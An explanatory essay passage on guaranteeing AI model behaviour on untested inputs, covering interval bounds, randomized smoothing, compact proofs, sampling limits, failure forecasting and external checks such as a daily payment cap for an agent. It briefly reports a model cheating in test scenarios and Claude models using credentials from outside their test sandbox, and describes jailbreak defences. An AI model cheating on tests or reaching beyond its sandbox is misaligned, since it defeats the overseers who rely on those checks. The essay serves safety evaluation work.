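Many of these orderings are still useful as rough guides. People's sense of difficulty predicts how well models do overall. Gema and colleagues found that models stayed highly accurate when they reasoned for longer on standard arithmetic tests, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to its problems.

A trend of this kind allows exceptions, and a single exception is enough to make a worst-case test unreliable. Suppose a model answers 99% of easy questions correctly and 60% of hard ones. Difficulty then predicts its average performance very well, but the model would still get about ten of every 1,000 easy questions wrong. If its errors were independent, the chance of getting all 1,000 right would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Solving even many hard questions would not rule out a mistake on a particular easy one.

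An average can also hide where failures occur. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate is the mean of 25 scenarios, so it would be the same if the model cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. For a company whose work resembled that scenario, the relevant figure would be 20%.

Even a steady trend may depend on which inputs the testers included. Gema and colleagues had to write new tasks to find the harm from longer reasoning, because existing benchmarks barely showed it. If only 1% of a benchmark's questions contained distractions, and longer reasoning lowered accuracy on those from 100% to 85%, the overall score would fall by 0.15 percentage points. A small gain on the other questions would then raise the overall score despite the harm.

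## What can be guaranteed without monotonicity?

If nobody can show that a model is monotone, passing a hard test doesn't certify the easier cases. Other methods can still establish something about untested inputs. The strongest need access to the model's weights, and so far they work only for small networks or small changes to an input. Sampling works for models of any size, but it can only put an upper limit on how often they fail. Developers can also put a simple check outside the model to limit what it can do.

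### Functions that both rise and fall

A firm's profit rises with sales and falls with costs. If sales are between 10 and 20 and costs are between 3 and 5, profit is highest when sales are 20 and costs are 3, so that one calculation gives an upper limit on profit for every other combination.

Sometimes the same input raises the output in one part of a formula and lowers it in another. A function f is *mixed monotone*, as *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) explains, if we can split it into an increasing and a decreasing component. More exactly, there must be a function h(x, y) that never falls as x rises, never rises as y rises, and equals f(x) when y = x. If x lies between a and b, then

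f(x) = h(x, x) ≤ h(b, x) ≤ h(b, a)

so h(b, a) is an upper bound on f. In the same way, h(a, b) is a lower bound.

The expression x − x is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, the function h(x, y) = x − y gives an upper bound of h(1, 0) = 1 and a lower bound of h(0, 1) = −1. The upper bound treats x as 1 in one place and 0 in the other, which can't happen. A test based on bounds like these is cautious but may reject a sound system.

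Almost any function of practical interest is mixed monotone. *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity* (2018) proves this for every function of one variable whose total rise and fall is finite on each bounded interval. The usefulness of the bounds therefore depends on how close they are to the function's true minimum and maximum. Dividing the range into smaller pieces tightens them. For x − x, two equal pieces shrink the bounds to −½ and ½, and 100 shrink them to −0.01 and 0.01. But dividing each of ten inputs into 100 pieces gives 10²⁰ combinations to check.

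### Passing intervals through a network

*Interval bound propagation* applies the same idea to a neural network one layer at a time. It starts with lower and upper limits for each input. To find the largest possible weighted sum, it uses the upper limit wherever the weight is positive and the lower limit wherever the weight is negative. Activation functions such as ReLU never decrease, so the method can apply them directly to the limits.

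Interval arithmetic can give bounds wider than the true range. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals min(x, 1) when x is at least 0, so its output is between 0 and 1 for x between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds the first unit between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it concludes only that the difference is between −1 and 2.

More precise methods express the limits as formulas in the original input, so terms can cancel. They can also split the problem according to which units are on. For x between 1 and 2, both units are on, and the formula x − (x − 1) gives exactly 1. For x between 0 and 1, only the first is on, and the output is x. Together, the two cases give the exact range. The best tools in the 2026 verification competition combined both steps.

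In deeper networks, plain intervals can give bounds that are correct but far too wide to prove anything useful. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of the formulas with plain intervals to save memory. This barely changed the bounds for one two-layer network, but moved them by up to 5.6 for a four-layer network and up to 792 for a six-layer one.

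One solution is to train the network so that simple bounds work well. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* by penalising the worst result that the intervals allowed. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the leading methods for training certifiable networks still use interval bounds.

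Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and a verifier proved that for 66.04% the answer stayed correct under any change of up to 2/255 to each pixel value. A different network classified 57.19% correctly, with 35.49% proved correct under changes of up to 8/255. About 5% of 60,000 checks across six networks remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

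*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) notes that verifiers for transformers can now handle models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But the verifiers' bounds apply only to small changes within one given text.

### Certificates for a neighbourhood

*Randomized smoothing* can certify the answer for small changes to an input without any knowledge of the network's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an input many times, run the network on each noisy copy, and return the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

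R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by up to 0.64, or 100 values by up to 0.064 each, without changing the smoothed answer.

The proof uses a worst-case classifier rather than a worst-case input. Among all two-class classifiers that give the top answer with probability 0.9, the one most sensitive to a given change has a flat boundary perpendicular to that change. For this classifier, a change of size d lowers the probability of the top answer to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, a change of 0.3 lowers it to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. After the same change, every other classifier with the same starting probability, including the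 network being tested, gives the top answer with at least this probability. No method could certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the worst-case classifier is consistent with them.

The certificate applies to the smoothed version of the network, not the original, and has a small chance of being wrong because testers must estimate the probabilities from samples. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 but only 12% at a radius of 3. The method needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, which *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes as impractical for large models.

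### Why small changes mean less for text

Slightly changing every pixel of an image gives another image, but a word such as "bank" can't be changed slightly in this way. Developers can instead add noise to *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model, but the resulting neighbourhood may contain no other text. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 and a smaller model using neighbourhoods with a radius of 0.001 to 0.002, only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. Within these neighbourhoods, they could certify properties such as which token a part of the model weighted most. For the deeper layers, their certificates also relied on an error estimate from sampling.

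Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead draw a region around the embeddings of each word's synonyms, so that it includes real alternative sentences. They used these regions to bound how far individual layers of a model can differ from the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. Existing verifiers could not follow a region through the whole model. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases, and no method, however precise, could certify that the prediction stays the same in those cases.

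SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It adapts smoothing to text by changing random characters in several copies of a prompt and combining the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attacks become less successful gradually, so it assumes only that an attack fails with at least some measured probability after that many changes. If that probability is 90% and the copies are independent, an attack would succeed on most of 11 copies only about 0.03% of the time. But a new kind of attack might survive more changes, and 90% would then be too high. Erase-and-check needs no such assumption about attacks, but it covers only added tokens.

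### Proofs based on how a network works

Understanding how a network reaches its answers can sometimes shorten a proof that covers all its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers found that the networks gave much more weight to larger numbers and copied the most heavily weighted ones to the output.

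One of their proofs reduces each list to simpler ones. For the list [5, 20, 63, 12], the simpler lists also end in 12 and have 63 as their largest number, but they contain at most one of 5 and 20, as in [5, 5, 63, 12] and [20, 20, 63, 12]. Roughly, if the network answers 63 on all the simpler lists, it must also answer 63 on the original, because the network takes a weighted average of what the numbers contribute, so 5 and 20 together can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. Covering an input this way takes several simpler tests, whereas a covering set needs only one harder test.

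An even shorter proof groups together the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst contribution from each group. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | About 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler lists | About 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also assume the worst within groups of small numbers | About 2²¹ | 70.2% |

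Checking the simpler lists takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running the network on every list. The resulting bound allows errors on about 787,000 lists, while the networks made errors on about 13,000.

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the same as with x − x. The networks contain small irregularities that Gross and colleagues couldn't explain, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. When the researchers simplified several tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became worthless.

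No proof of this kind yet covers a full language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explains that researchers previously had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task, and shows how to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this gave useful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified the part of a GPT-2-sized model that closes quotation marks. The verification took 67 seconds but covered only a fixed set of 1,280 prompts.

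### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the kinds of prompts it will receive in use. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is about 3/n.

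Random testing requires no access to the weights and no ordering of the inputs, but its guarantee is modest. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses, and lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take about 3 million tests. The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, so tests on ordinary users' prompts don't limit how often an attacker who searches for failing prompts will succeed.

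Plain sampling can't measure very rare failures. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, it almost always finds zero failures whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Two newer methods make rare failures easier to observe:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrects for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in a million times, each occurrence counts as 0.00001 of a failure.
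- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides a rare event into a chain of more common steps. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, could be the product of nine steps with a probability of 1/10 each, which are much easier to estimate.

### Forecasting failures that testing hasn't found

Tests that a model passes can also tell us about its risk of failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each prompt produces a harmful response, which may be small but not zero. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. The points often lie close to a straight line, which they extend to predict the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

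For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 100,000 has a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

The forecasts for prompts seeking dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous error. The researchers assumed that the test prompts and later prompts came from the same distribution.

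The method did worse on some real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts marked as toxic and predicted the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

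A forecast can fail badly if the tests leave out a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A set of one million test prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about 100. The line fitted to the test results would describe only the other prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make their failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of 3.2 for one model on the toxic prompts. They warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk.

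### A monotone check around the model

Developers may not need to prove anything about a model if something outside it limits the harm. Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse vehicle, and a separate device limits its speed to 2 m/s, whatever speed the network requests. The stopping distance rises with speed and load, so the hardest case is a fully loaded vehicle moving at 2 m/s. If the vehicle stops within 1 metre in that case on a given floor, it will also stop within 1 metre on that floor at any lower speed or load. This worst-case test of the vehicle is valid even if the network's requests follow no pattern, but it doesn't show that the network will brake when someone steps in front of the vehicle.

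A similar check could limit an AI agent that makes payments. It would add up the day's outgoing payments and refuse any that would take the total above $10,000. Payments never lower the total, so the agent can't use one payment to get another under the limit. A limit of $1,000 on each payment would be much weaker, because the agent could make 50 payments of $900.

The check certifies only the quantity it measures, so it would allow, for example, a $9,000 payment to a fraudster. It must also cover every way the agent can pay, which matters in practice because Claude models have sometimes used credentials from outside their test sandbox.

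A limit on harm also makes sampling more useful. Suppose the agent makes no wrongful payments in 3,000 independent simulated days that resemble real use. We can then be 95% confident that it would make such payments on at most about 0.1% of days. Since it can't lose more than $10,000 in a day, the expected loss is at most about $10 a day. Without the check, sampling could not bound the expected loss, because a rare failure might cost any amount.

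We can also make any score monotone by taking its highest value over the input and all easier inputs. A practical version is to score every short window of a text and report the maximum, but this increases false alarms.

Sometimes no simple quantity separates safe states from unsafe ones, so developers train a neural network to tell them apart. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on nine control tasks. For each task, a verifier must prove that every state the network marks as safe is within the system's safety limits and always leads to another state marked as safe. The proof covers a whole bounded range of states, unlike a certificate for one image and its neighbours. But the tasks have only two to six state variables, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

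For a large language model that handles ordinary text, sampling and outside checks are currently the most practical options. The table compares them with the other methods:

| Method | What it assumes | Inputs covered | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Access to the weights | Every input in a chosen numerical range | Limits on the output, which may be loose |
| Randomized smoothing | Many noisy runs, and a meaningful measure of distance | Inputs close to the one tested | The same answer from the smoothed model, with high probability |
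| Compact proofs | Access to the weights and an explanation of how they work | Every input in a stated set | A minimum average accuracy |
| Random sampling | Independent tests that resemble real use | Inputs drawn in the same way | A limit on the failure rate, with stated confidence |
| Forecasting | The same, and a trend that continues | A larger number of inputs drawn in the same way | An estimate of the worst case, without a guarantee |
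| Monotone check | A check that the model can't bypass, and harm that rises with the measured quantity | Everything the model receives | A limit on the measured quantity |
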